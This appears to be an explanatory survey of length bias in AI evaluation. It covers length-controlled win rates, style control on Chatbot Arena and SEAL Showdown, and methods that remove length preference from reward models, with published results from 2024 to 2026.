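Length-controlled win rates became AlpacaEval's default on 12 March 2024. The leaderboard now seems inactive, since its latest official results date from 27 December 2024, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary entry by the software vendor Klu. Researchers still use the metric to evaluate training methods. Wizwand's *Chat on AlpacaEval Length Controlled (test)*, a page of collected benchmark results, lists scores from May 2026 for small models trained with a method called G-Zero.

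Arena-Hard has become a common alternative. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes its 500 difficult prompts, selected from 200,000 that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena. A model judge compares each answer with a reference answer in both orders, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the verdicts into scores. The first version, from April 2024, did not correct its main scores for length, though LMSYS printed each model's average answer length next to them. By October its developers had added style control, according to a copy of their documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto*. Style control uses the same idea as AlpacaEval's correction but also holds formatting equal, such as the number of headings and list items.

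Reporting length next to the score remains useful with Arena-Hard v2, the benchmark's successor. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, used it with GPT-4.1 as the judge to test ways of training models to write less. Reinforcement learning on quality alone raised the score of GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, from 28.3 to 60.2 on the hard prompts, with an average length of 7,199 tokens across three benchmarks. When training also favoured shorter answers among the good ones, the score was 59.3 and the average length was 4,904 tokens, almost a third lower. The score alone would not have shown this reduction. The token counts include reasoning as well as final answers, so they don't show exactly how much shorter the answers became.

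Other rankings have adopted similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking, published in September 2025, that is based on users' choices and controls for response length, formatting and loading time in a Bradley–Terry model. But the EvalScope evaluation toolkit does not support style-controlled win rates in its version of the original Arena-Hard benchmark, according to its *Arena Hard* page. Two published Arena-Hard scores may therefore differ simply because only one is corrected for length.

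## Length in public votes on Chatbot Arena, 2024 to 2026

AlpacaEval's developers checked their correction against Chatbot Arena, whose voters also have a length preference. The Arena votes show how people respond to length outside a small pool of paid workers. AlpacaFarm's 62% figure came from at most 16 crowdworkers, who judged answers to other people's instructions.

### How the site collects votes

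LMSYS launched Chatbot Arena in 2023, and the site later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. Visitors compare two anonymous answers to their own question and see the models' names only after they vote, according to Arena's *How It Works*. Votes cast with the names visible do not affect the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The operators also discard conversations in which a user tries to find out which model is answering. These account for less than 4% of votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

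Chatbot Arena's pool of voters is far larger than AlpacaFarm's. An early dataset, *chatbot_arena_conversations*, contains 33,000 conversations from 13,000 IP addresses, collected from April to June 2023. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a later set of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. The prompts in this later set are in more than 100 languages, and slightly more than half are in English. About 26% concern coding and 12% creative writing.

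Voters ask their own questions, so they can tell whether an answer is longer than they needed. But people often ask about things they do not know, which makes false claims in a long answer hard to notice. Arena's votes are therefore better evidence of what users like than of which answers are accurate.

### Adding style to the ranking

Arena ranks models with a Bradley–Terry regression. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control, which adds four terms for differences between the two answers. They cover length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The log-odds that answer A beats answer B become

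s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄,

where s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models and each z measures one difference in style:

z = normalize((feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)).

Dividing the length difference by the sum of the two lengths makes it relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20 tokens, or 2% of their combined length. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens also differ by 20, but that is 33% of their combined length. AlpacaEval's formula uses the absolute difference, so it would treat the two pairs alike.

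AlpacaEval also fits a separate length coefficient for each model, while Arena fits one for all models. Arena's length term therefore adjusts two models' scores by the same amount if their answers are equally long relative to their opponents', even if voters like the extra text from one model and ignore it from the other.

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four style terms, with formatting alone and with length alone:

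| Terms in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest coefficient, eight times that of lists. Adding the formatting terms hardly changed the length coefficient, but adding length reduced the list coefficient from 0.111 to 0.031. Most of the apparent preference for lists therefore came from the length of the answers that contained them.

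### From a coefficient to a vote

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, fitted the regression again with extra terms for emojis and tone. The length coefficient was 0.238, close to the earlier value. If two models are equally strong and their answers differ only in length, a one-unit advantage gives the longer answer a chance of

1 / (1 + exp(−0.238)) = 56%.

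The amount of extra text in one unit is less certain, because neither post defines "normalize". Normalizing usually means dividing by the standard deviation, which would make one unit a typical difference in length. If the standard deviation of the relative difference were 0.3, for example, an answer with a one-unit advantage would be almost twice as long as the other. Without rescaling, one unit would be the largest possible difference, reached only when the other answer is empty, and ordinary differences would matter much less.

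If one unit is a standard deviation and the differences are roughly normally distributed, voters would pick the longer answer in about 55% of evenly matched pairs. The figure for AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers was 62%, but that rate is unadjusted, whereas Arena's coefficient already accounts for formatting and differences in model strength.

An advantage of six percentage points (log-odds of 0.238) corresponds to about 41 points on the usual Elo scale. From the 2025 votes, LMArena's *Arena-Rank* calculates an example ranking without style control, in which only 63 points separate first place from tenth. If the coefficient is a true causal effect, a model whose answers were always one unit longer than its opponents' could gain most of that distance from length alone.

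### Models that rose and fell

In August 2024, five models shared sixth place on the overall leaderboard. Style control separated them, as the ranks below show. Claude 3 Opus, which ranked 16th before style control, is included for comparison.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
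| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The largest drops were among smaller, cheaper models. LMSYS introduced the analysis partly because users wondered why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The corrected ranking fits those users' experience better, but this is only anecdotal support, because in its post LMSYS did not compare the new ranking with an independent test of quality.

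Length was the most important style factor across all the votes, with a larger coefficient than formatting, but controlling for length moved Claude 3 Opus up two places, while controlling for formatting moved it up eight. The size of a correction depends on both the coefficient and how much a model's answers differ from its opponents' answers, so a model with unusually plain formatting can gain a lot even if the formatting coefficients are small. The formatting coefficients are also larger when length is left out, because they then include part of length's effect.

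Length mattered on casual questions and also on the harder prompts, where the correction moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second place to a tie for first, Claude 3 Opus from 14th to seventh, and Grok-2 mini from fifth to 13th.

### Tone and the Llama 4 case

Chen and colleagues tested whether cheerful, expressive answers had an advantage that length and formatting did not explain. They used a Google model to sort responses into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones in 64% of direct comparisons, but this figure is not adjusted for length or for which models wrote the responses. In the full regression, the coefficients were 0.029 for very positive responses, −0.026 for neutral ones and close to zero for emojis. Length still had the largest coefficient, at 0.238.

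With all these controls in place, Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. Chen and colleagues describe the two that fell as known for their style and emotional appeal, but do not report how much of each fall was due to length. An undated copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face lists a preview of Grok-3 first without style control and third with it, so at least part of its lead depended on length or formatting.

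Meta's Llama 4 models were the subject of a dispute that April. Meta had launched them with a high Arena ranking, but the model that earned the ranking was not the one it released to the public, as the software developer Simon Willison recounts. Style control can reduce the advantage that such a version gets from long or heavily formatted answers, but finding out how the released model would have scored requires new votes.

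Arena's current policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, addresses that problem separately. A developer that wants an early public listing must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can evaluate it again.

Developers can still test several unreleased variants under code names and see the results privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) criticises this private testing and the selective reporting of scores, and links unequal access to Arena's data with overfitting to the leaderboard. Private testing can favour longer answers because choosing the highest-scoring variant works much like best-of-n. If two variants are equally good but one writes longer answers that voters prefer, the developer will tend to release that one, even without intending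 to exploit length.

### The default ranking

Arena publishes its leaderboards for text, image input, web search and documents both with and without style control, according to its announcement of a public dataset. The style-controlled version is probably now the default for text, although Arena implies this on its pages rather than stating it outright. On 26 August 2025, Arena noted in its changelog that style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, so the search leaderboard would default to "ordinary Bradley-Terry". That exception makes sense only if style control was already the default elsewhere. The changelog begins in July 2025 and doesn't announce a switch for text, so the switch probably came before then.

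Readers comparing Arena scores from different years should check whether each table adjusts for length. A model can drop several places from one table to the next because only the second makes this adjustment, even if voters like its answers as much as before.

### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's ranking, SEAL Showdown, instead collects votes while users chat with a model of their choice. It occasionally offers them two answers to their latest message, one from that model and one from another. Users can decline the comparison before seeing the answers. Otherwise, they choose the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad", without knowing which model wrote which.

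Scale AI found that an answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. If position on the screen makes no difference, the remaining 13% were ties, and the longer answer won 77% of the comparisons that had a winner. But 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 words, so in many of these pairs the longer answer could have contained much more information. The rates are also not adjusted for which models wrote the answers.

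The table shows ranks with no adjustment, with an adjustment for length, formatting or loading time alone, and with all three.

| Model | None | Length | Formatting | Loading time | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
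| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

The Gemini models wrote the longest answers on average and lost the most from the adjustment for length. OpenAI's o3 gained from the adjustment for formatting because its answers were often in plain text. Scale AI attributes part of the Gemini models' original ranking to users' bias toward longer responses. The regression supports the weaker claim that their ranking depended on something associated with length, which could include useful detail.

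Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought. Longer answers also take longer to appear in full, so the coefficient for loading time may include some of the effect of length. If so, it would be risky to interpret either coefficient on its own.

SEAL Showdown makes it less likely that the length preference is specific to Arena's visitors. About 60% of its participants made three comparisons or fewer, and coding made up 12% of its prompts, about half of Arena's share. Still, both groups chose to use a chatbot site, and neither represents the public. SEAL Showdown's users had a median age of 31, and 89% had been to college.

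### Good reasons for longer answers

Both rankings include a term for each model, so a strong model that always writes long answers does not by itself raise the length coefficient. The coefficient depends largely on whether a model does better when its answers are longer than usual relative to its opponents'. But a model's longer answers may also be its better ones. For example, it might explain its reasoning on one question and refuse another in a single sentence. Votes for the explanation then raise the coefficient, even if the voters don't care about length.

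The coefficient could also understate how much voters like length for its own sake. If models ramble when they do not know the answer, their longest answers will often be poor. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that some things, such as written reasoning, can make an answer both longer and better. It proposed randomised trials to measure the effect of length directly.

Like AlpacaEval's correction, the adjustment can penalise a thorough model. For example, a model might win 60% of votes against another with answers that are one unit longer on average because they include steps that users need. With the 2024 coefficient of 0.249, its estimated win rate at equal length would be about 54%, so it would lose most of its lead.

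The mix of voters and questions also affects the coefficient. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and it began counting those votes in May. This brings in people who had not set out to compare models, and longer and harder prompts. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias, much as it had for length.

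Finally, a single length coefficient averages over very different tasks. LMArena found the style coefficients fairly stable over time, but the effect of length may still differ between kinds of questions, as the exception for search suggests. Suppose half of all votes concern open-ended advice, where the true length coefficient is 0.5, and the other half concern code, where it is zero. A shared coefficient would be about 0.25. It would lower the score of a model that wrote long answers only to coding questions, even though the length had not helped it. It would also remove only about half of the undeserved gain of a model that padded its advice.

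## Taking length out of reward models, 2024 to 2026

Leaderboard operators can correct for length after people have voted, but developers who train a model on a reward model's scores must correct for it before training, because training reinforces whatever scores highly. Singhal and colleagues tried several such corrections in 2023, with mixed results. Researchers can also use later methods to test what length contributes. If length were purely an artefact, a reward model should agree with people just as often after the correction.

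### How uneven the data are

The preference for longer answers varies a lot between datasets. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) measured the texts in HH-RLHF, the set of human comparisons that Saito and colleagues had used to test GPT-4. Across about 169,000 pairs, the chosen texts average 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of less than three words. In OpenAssistant, another set of human comparisons, people preferred the longer answer in 66% of test pairs.

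Length may still matter in HH-RLHF despite the small average gap. The texts seem to include the earlier conversation, which both members of a pair share, so the difference looks small relative to the totals. The dataset also mixes helpfulness comparisons with harmlessness comparisons, and the latter can favour shorter answers, so opposite preferences may cancel out. When Oprea and Bâra gave their best reward model length as an extra input, its agreement with the labels rose from 72% to 75%. A toxicity score helped more, raising it to 78%.

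### ODIN: a separate output for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tried to collect the influence of length in one place and then throw it away. Their reward model has two output layers, or heads, on top of the same language model. One gives a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. Training has three parts:

- The usual pairwise loss applies to the sum r_Q + r_L, so the two scores together must predict which answer people preferred.
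- A second term, |corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length), is smallest when r_L follows length perfectly and r_Q has no correlation with it.
- A third term penalises overlap between the weights of the two heads, so that they rely on different features of the text.

After training, the developer discards the length head, r_L, and uses only the quality head, r_Q. The length head can learn the relationship between length and the labels, so training pushes the quality head less strongly to learn it.

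Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained the model on 22,065 OpenAssistant comparisons. The table shows how often each version agreed with the human choice.

| Reward model | All pairs | People preferred the longer answer | People preferred the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without the overlap penalty | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

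The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to about 0.01, while overall agreement fell by less than a point. Based on these figures, length appears to be almost entirely an artefact.

However, the other two columns imply that ODIN still picked the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the standard model and 66% for people. A score can have no correlation with length and still be higher for the longer answer in most pairs, because the correlation pools answers to different questions. For example, if difficult questions tend to get long answers with low scores, those answers can offset a preference for the longer of two answers to the same question. ODIN therefore removed less of the length preference than the correlation suggests, and its small loss of agreement does not show how much agreement would be lost by removing the preference completely.

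ODIN improved the models trained on its scores. Chen, Zhu and colleagues ran PPO and ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, with many settings and compared the best results at each average response length. At lengths of 210 tokens or more, GPT-4 rated the ODIN-trained models higher than those trained on the standard reward model. Eight college students also preferred the ODIN-trained models when the models compared had similar average lengths. These gains suggest that the quality head rewarded better content, at least by the raters' standards.

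### Subtracting what length predicts

Retraining a reward model is expensive, and Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of an existing one instead. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(length of y).

One method estimates the length bias in an answer's score by averaging the scores of other answers of similar length. A more refined version fits a regression around each length and gives the most weight to the answers closest in length. Both versions then subtract the estimate from the original score.

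Suppose answers of 500 characters score 1.0 on average and answers of 1,500 characters score 1.8. A 500-character answer that scores 1.5 ranks below a 1,500-character answer that scores 2.0. Subtracting the average score for each length leaves the short answer with 0.5 and the long one with 0.2, so the short answer now ranks higher.

The method assumes that answers of every length are equally good on average, so it treats any trend in scores with length as bias. Like the leaderboard corrections, it also removes any advantage that longer answers deserve.

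Huang and colleagues corrected 33 reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of labelled answer pairs. Combining the regression with a fixed penalty per character nevertheless raised accuracy by 3.11 points on average, and no model lost more than about one point. Relying on length had therefore made most of these models less accurate on RewardBench. The regression alone reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02.

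An independent test shows that the regression can overcorrect. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) applied it to two reward models, FsfairX and GRM, on the RM-Bench benchmark. The answer with the more elaborate style is right in the benchmark's easy pairs and wrong in its hard pairs.

| Reward model | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
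|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, corrected | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| GRM | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM, corrected | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on easy and hard pairs. The correction brought GRM close to this without lowering its accuracy. With FsfairX, it replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones, a change that the overall accuracy does not reflect.

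The same trade-off appeared in training. Shinoda and colleagues used FsfairX to choose preferred and rejected answers, then trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on those choices with DPO. Correcting FsfairX's scores raised Gemma's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 55.3% to 60.6% but lowered its raw win rate from 58.6% to 51.3%. It also shortened Gemma's answers by about a fifth. Huang and colleagues also reported gains of roughly 7 to 9.5 points in the length-controlled rate, but that metric favours shorter answers more than the raw one does.

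Shinoda and colleagues propose a gentler correction. They find the units inside a reward model whose activity varies with length or another feature of style, and fix those units at their median values. This avoids most of the trade-offs but changes much less. FsfairX's accuracy on hard pairs fell from 49.8% to 49.0%, so its preference for elaborate answers remained.

### Letting the question decide

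The methods above apply the same correction to every question, and *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) argues that this reduces their accuracy. A request to "explain to me like I'm five" may call for a long answer, while a question about what makes garlic taste spicy may need only a short one.

Their own method keeps ODIN's two heads and adds a third, which reads only the question and decides how much length should count:

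reward = r_Q(x, y) + w(x) · r_L(x, y).

Length has almost no effect when w(x) is close to zero, while a large positive value favors the longer answer. The reward model learns w(x) from the same human comparisons as everything else.

Bu and colleagues compared this with a standard reward model, ODIN, and length balancing, the data-filtering method Singhal and colleagues had tested. They trained all four on WebGPT's comparisons. The last column below is an estimate that assumes people preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs, the rate Singhal and colleagues found in WebGPT.

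| Reward model | Agreement with people | Errors when people preferred the longer answer | Errors when people preferred the shorter answer | Picks the longer answer (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 73% |
| Length-balanced | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 48% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 48% |
| Question-dependent | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 59% |

The uniform corrections lowered agreement by three to four points, apparently because they removed a preference for longer answers that people do have. The standard model exaggerated that preference, and the question-dependent model came close to the human rate.

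Bu and colleagues call the pairs in which people chose the longer answer "length-sensitive" and the others "length-neutral". The data do not fully support these names, because the pairs were split by which answer won, not by the question. Any method that picks longer answers less often will make more errors on the first group and fewer on the second. The rise in errors from 19.5% to about 45% therefore does not show that the corrections fail on a particular kind of question. A separate test on Reddit questions, in which the researchers lengthened one answer and shortened the other, provides better evidence. The effect of length on the question-dependent model's choices varied across forums, such as those on cooking and law, roughly in line with how strongly length predicted human ratings in each forum.

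The harm from uniform correction also depends on the data. In the table below, the Stack and RM-static rows show how models trained on WebGPT performed on other datasets, and the remaining rows differ in the underlying language model. RM-static is a subset of HH-RLHF.

| Test | Standard | Length-balanced | ODIN | Question-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, Vicuna 7B | 62.2% | 59.1% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
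| WebGPT, Vicuna 13B | 63.3% | 57.6% | 58.7% | 62.9% |
| WebGPT, Llama 3 8B | 64.5% | 61.0% | 60.2% | 63.3% |
| Stack | 60.7% | 54.2% | 54.4% | 59.1% |
| RM-static | 63.4% | 63.3% | 63.1% | 65.1% |

Uniform correction lowered performance by six or seven points on Stack and by almost nothing on RM-static, which fits the small length gap that Oprea and Bâra found in HH-RLHF. But the corrected models' scores on RM-static still correlated with length at 0.23 to 0.32, down from 0.66, so the correction removed only part of the length bias there. The question-dependent model beat both uniform corrections in all five rows but beat the standard model in only two.

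Question-dependent rewards had a clearer advantage after training with PPO. The model trained on them wrote answers about 13% shorter than the model trained on standard rewards. GPT-4o preferred its answers 37% of the time and the standard model's 28%, and rated the rest as ties. The ODIN-trained model roughly matched the standard one (28% to 31%), and the length-balanced one lost (25% to 45%). Any preference GPT-4o has for longer answers cannot explain the question-dependent model's lead, since that model's answers were shorter.

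### Correct answers made longer

All of Bu and colleagues' agreement figures rely on human choices or votes. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided this by using school mathematics problems, where they could check whether an answer was correct. A small Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and they kept one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. They measured how often a reward model preferred the correct solution to the incorrect one, both before and after the expansion. Any difference between the two rates comes from the expansion.

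All five reward models performed significantly differently on short and long correct solutions, but not in the same direction. An older model built on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct solution was short and much better when it was long, so it was mostly responding to length. Several newer models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, did worse when the correct solution was long. Their developers had selected training data to prevent a preference for verbose answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that such efforts can create the opposite bias. Alternatively, the expansions may have introduced mistaken or confusing steps, which a good reward model should mark down.

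Fein and colleagues then removed length from inside the reward models. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, before it computes the score. They averaged h over the long correct solutions, subtracted the average over the short ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents verbosity. Replacing h with

h − (p · h)p

removes whatever lies along that direction. The gap between long and short solutions shrank, and accuracy on the short ones did not fall. Nor did accuracy on RewardBench 2 fall significantly. Where a label records correctness, then, length seems to be largely removable without loss. But mathematics answers are an easy case, since a correct solution stays correct at almost any length, whereas advice may improve when it covers more.

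### Pressure on other cues

A reward model with no length preference may still have other biases. Fein and colleagues found that their reward models' accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty. When longer answers no longer score higher, training may instead raise scores by making answers sound more confident.

*Reward Bias Substitution*, by several of the same researchers, tests this. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. Without the penalty, training left the model's expressed confidence and accuracy unchanged. With it, answers became shorter as intended, but the model became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did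 not change.

The experiment shows that the penalty caused these changes, but not exactly how. A model that writes less has less room to express doubt or reason towards an answer, so brevity could explain some of the shift. The researchers also measured a link between length and sycophancy in the responses of eight language models, so a similar shift towards agreeing with the user is possible, but the training experiment demonstrates only the shift in confidence.

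Tests on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere. The researchers prove that a correction that works, one that moves the bias and one that makes the trained model worse can all produce identical scores on such a set, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Training leads the model to write different answers, and the three corrections may differ only on those. The researchers surveyed 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved. They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two starting models, or to select among their answers, and then measuring confidence and sycophancy as well as length and correctness.

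### Pairs in which people chose the plainer answer

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, correct several preferences together. Like Fein and colleagues, they look for directions that represent length, confidence and other features, but they edit only the final weights that turn h into a score. They choose the strength of each edit so that agreement with held-out human choices falls by no more than a set amount. For a new dataset, the method selects the edits that matter most without using labels.

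One test set, drawn from Arena's 140,000 conversations, consists of pairs of answers in which voters preferred the shorter, plainer one. Five unedited reward models scored the voters' choice higher in 20% to 51% of these pairs, or 33% on average. Combining several edits to the models raised the average by 18 points, to about 51%. The gain ranged from 7 to 36 points, depending on the model.

The low starting scores show how often these reward models scored the more styled answer higher when the vote went the other way. The improvement is harder to interpret, because a rule that always picked the shorter, plainer answer would score 100% on this set. A matching set in which the longer, more styled answer won the vote is also necessary. On RM-Bench, FsfairX gained 30 points on hard pairs only by losing 29 on easy ones. Liu and colleagues' limit on lost agreement offers some protection against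 such a reversal.

They also used an edited reward model for best-of-n sampling and for training. The resulting answers had less unnecessary text and less sycophancy, with similar quality, as judged by Claude Sonnet 5. Reducing the reward for length did not make the models more sycophantic in this case, perhaps because the method can correct both biases.

### What a loss of agreement means

When a correction lowers agreement with human choices, as on WebGPT and Stack, the simplest explanation is that length helped to predict those choices. That does not mean longer answers are better. Suppose a reward model judges 100 pairs. In 90 of them, length doesn't help, and the model matches the human choice 54 times. In the other 10, people chose the longer answer. A model that uses length matches all 10, for a total of 64. Without length, it guesses on those 10 and matches 5 on average, for a total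 of 59.

The five-point loss has two possible explanations, and the agreement figures are the same under both. The 10 longer answers may have been no better, and people chose them because they looked thorough. In that case the correction removed only bias, and the lower score is the better result. Or each longer answer may have contained a useful fact that the reward model could recognise only through length, in which case the correction removed a real signal of quality.

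The method used to remove length bias can also lower a reward model's accuracy. Length balancing, for example, discards training pairs, and a model trained on less data may be less accurate. An unchanged score does not prove that length was an artefact either, since ODIN's agreement score held steady while it still favoured longer answers.

Uniform length corrections repeatedly reduced agreement with human choices on WebGPT and Stack, which suggests that length is not purely an artefact in those choices. The results also show that standard reward models often give length more weight than people do. Deciding how much weight length deserves requires labels that do not depend on annotators' preferences, such as checked answers to mathematics problems, or a direct measure of what the extra text contributes.

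## Separating useful content from length, 2024 to 2026

Unlike mathematics problems, most questions people ask a chatbot do not have answers that researchers can check. Since 2024, researchers have tried to determine how useful the extra text in a long answer is by measuring how much information it adds, comparing answers of equal length, and making the weaker of two answers the longer one.

### Desirability and information mass

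Hu, Song and colleagues took the first of these routes in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, which dates from 2024 and appeared in conference proceedings in 2025. They start from the idea that length is only a surface feature, so judges who favour long answers must be responding to something that comes with it. They treat the quality of an answer z to an instruction x, as an annotator e perceives it, as a function of two components:

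Q_e(z | x) ← {D_e(z | x), H_e(z | x)}.

D is desirability, the probability that the annotator will accept the answer. It covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition it does not depend on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which normally grows with length. The answer with the higher Q wins the comparison. The paper does not specify how D and H combine into Q.

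To put a number on information mass, Hu and colleagues use an entropy formula that John von Neumann developed for quantum mechanics:

H = −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ.

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1, of a matrix computed from a language model's internal representations of the words in a text. Each eigenvalue is the share of the variation in those representations that lies in one direction. When the representations are all similar, one eigenvalue is close to 1 and H is close to 0, and H rises as the representations become more varied and the eigenvalues more even.

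Entropy measures how varied a text is, not how useful or true it is, so an anecdote about an unrelated subject can raise it by bringing in new words. Desirability is defined by what the annotator accepts, so any change in the win rate that entropy doesn't explain can count as a change in desirability. This would make the split between the two hard to prove wrong, though it is a helpful way to organise experiments.

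### Varying one component at a time

To vary desirability, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for biased, contradictory, illogical, toxic or rambling answers to AlpacaEval's instructions, and separately for relevant or logical ones. They kept the average entropy of these answers as close as they could to that of the model's ordinary answers. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each set with the ordinary answers. All five kinds of bad answer won far less than half of their comparisons, while the relevant and logical ones won more than half.

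In another condition, they pasted the ordinary answer three times in a row, which tripled its length without adding information. The judge preferred the single copy more often than not. This kind of padding is easy to spot, like the repeated lists on MT-Bench. Llama 3 70B gave similar results as a judge, but the much smaller Llama 3 8B was far more favourable to the repeated answers.

Unlike the judge, the entropy measure did not distinguish relevant from irrelevant information. The rambling answers, generated with instructions to include trivia, unrelated details and digressions, had about the same entropy as ordinary answers.

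Hu and colleagues varied information mass by prompting GPT-4 Turbo for only the most crucial points or for thorough detail, then compared these answers with its ordinary ones. The concise answers won 16.0% of comparisons with the ordinary ones, and the detailed answers won 65.8%. Information mass was lowest in the concise answers and highest in the detailed ones. They conclude that length affects the win rate mainly by adding information.

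The experiment does not fully support this conclusion. The prompts changed length and information together, and entropy rose with word count across six sets of instructions. The prompts may also have changed desirability, even though they did not mention it, since a request to cover "all relevant aspects" could make an answer more relevant. The pasted answers do show that this judge does not favor extra length that adds no information. A complementary test would add information without adding words, for example by replacing a vague paragraph with a dense one of the same length.

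In an early version of the paper, ten reward models scored the same three kinds of answer. All ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest, with averages of 4.1 for detailed, 3.2 for ordinary and 1.2 for concise answers. These scores also don't separate the effect of length from that of information.

### Comparing answers of matched length

Hu and colleagues propose a benchmark, AdapAlpaca, as an alternative to the length-controlled win rate. It pairs each answer with a reference answer of similar length before the judge sees them. GPT-4 Turbo wrote five reference answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, one in each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. For instance, the judge compares a 450-word answer with the reference answer of 400 to 600 words.

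They also asked people to judge the answers. They divided the instructions into eight parts, assigned each part to five participants and randomised which answer appeared on the left. The table gives the win rates of three sets of GPT-4 Turbo's answers, first against its ordinary answers and then against references of matched length. The answers in the last row came from a prompt that asked for rich detail, relevance and logical order.

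| Answers | People, ordinary reference | Judge, ordinary reference | Length-controlled | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

People preferred detailed answers to the ordinary reference 51 points more often than they preferred concise ones. When the references were about as long as the answers, the difference was 26 points. The model judge's differences were almost the same, at 50 and 27 points. Matching the lengths therefore removed about half of the detailed answers' advantage for both people and the model. That half includes the effect of any useful facts in the additional words, as well as any length bias.

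Some of the other half may still come from length, because the bands are wide. The references in the shortest band average 146 words, so a 50-word answer would be compared with a reference almost three times as long. This could partly explain why concise answers won fewer than 30% of their matched comparisons.

Hu and colleagues use the table to criticise the length-controlled win rate, which differs from people's choices by as much as 24 points, but the comparison is unfair because the rate estimates what would happen at equal length, while people were choosing between answers of unequal length. The human figures for references of similar length are a better standard. By that standard, the length-controlled rate is 6 points too high for the concise answers, 2 points too low for the detailed ones and almost 10 points too low for the answers in the last row. There, the statistical correction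 removed the whole gain from the prompt, although people still preferred those answers 59% of the time when the references were of similar length. This is some of the most direct evidence that the correction can take away deserved wins.

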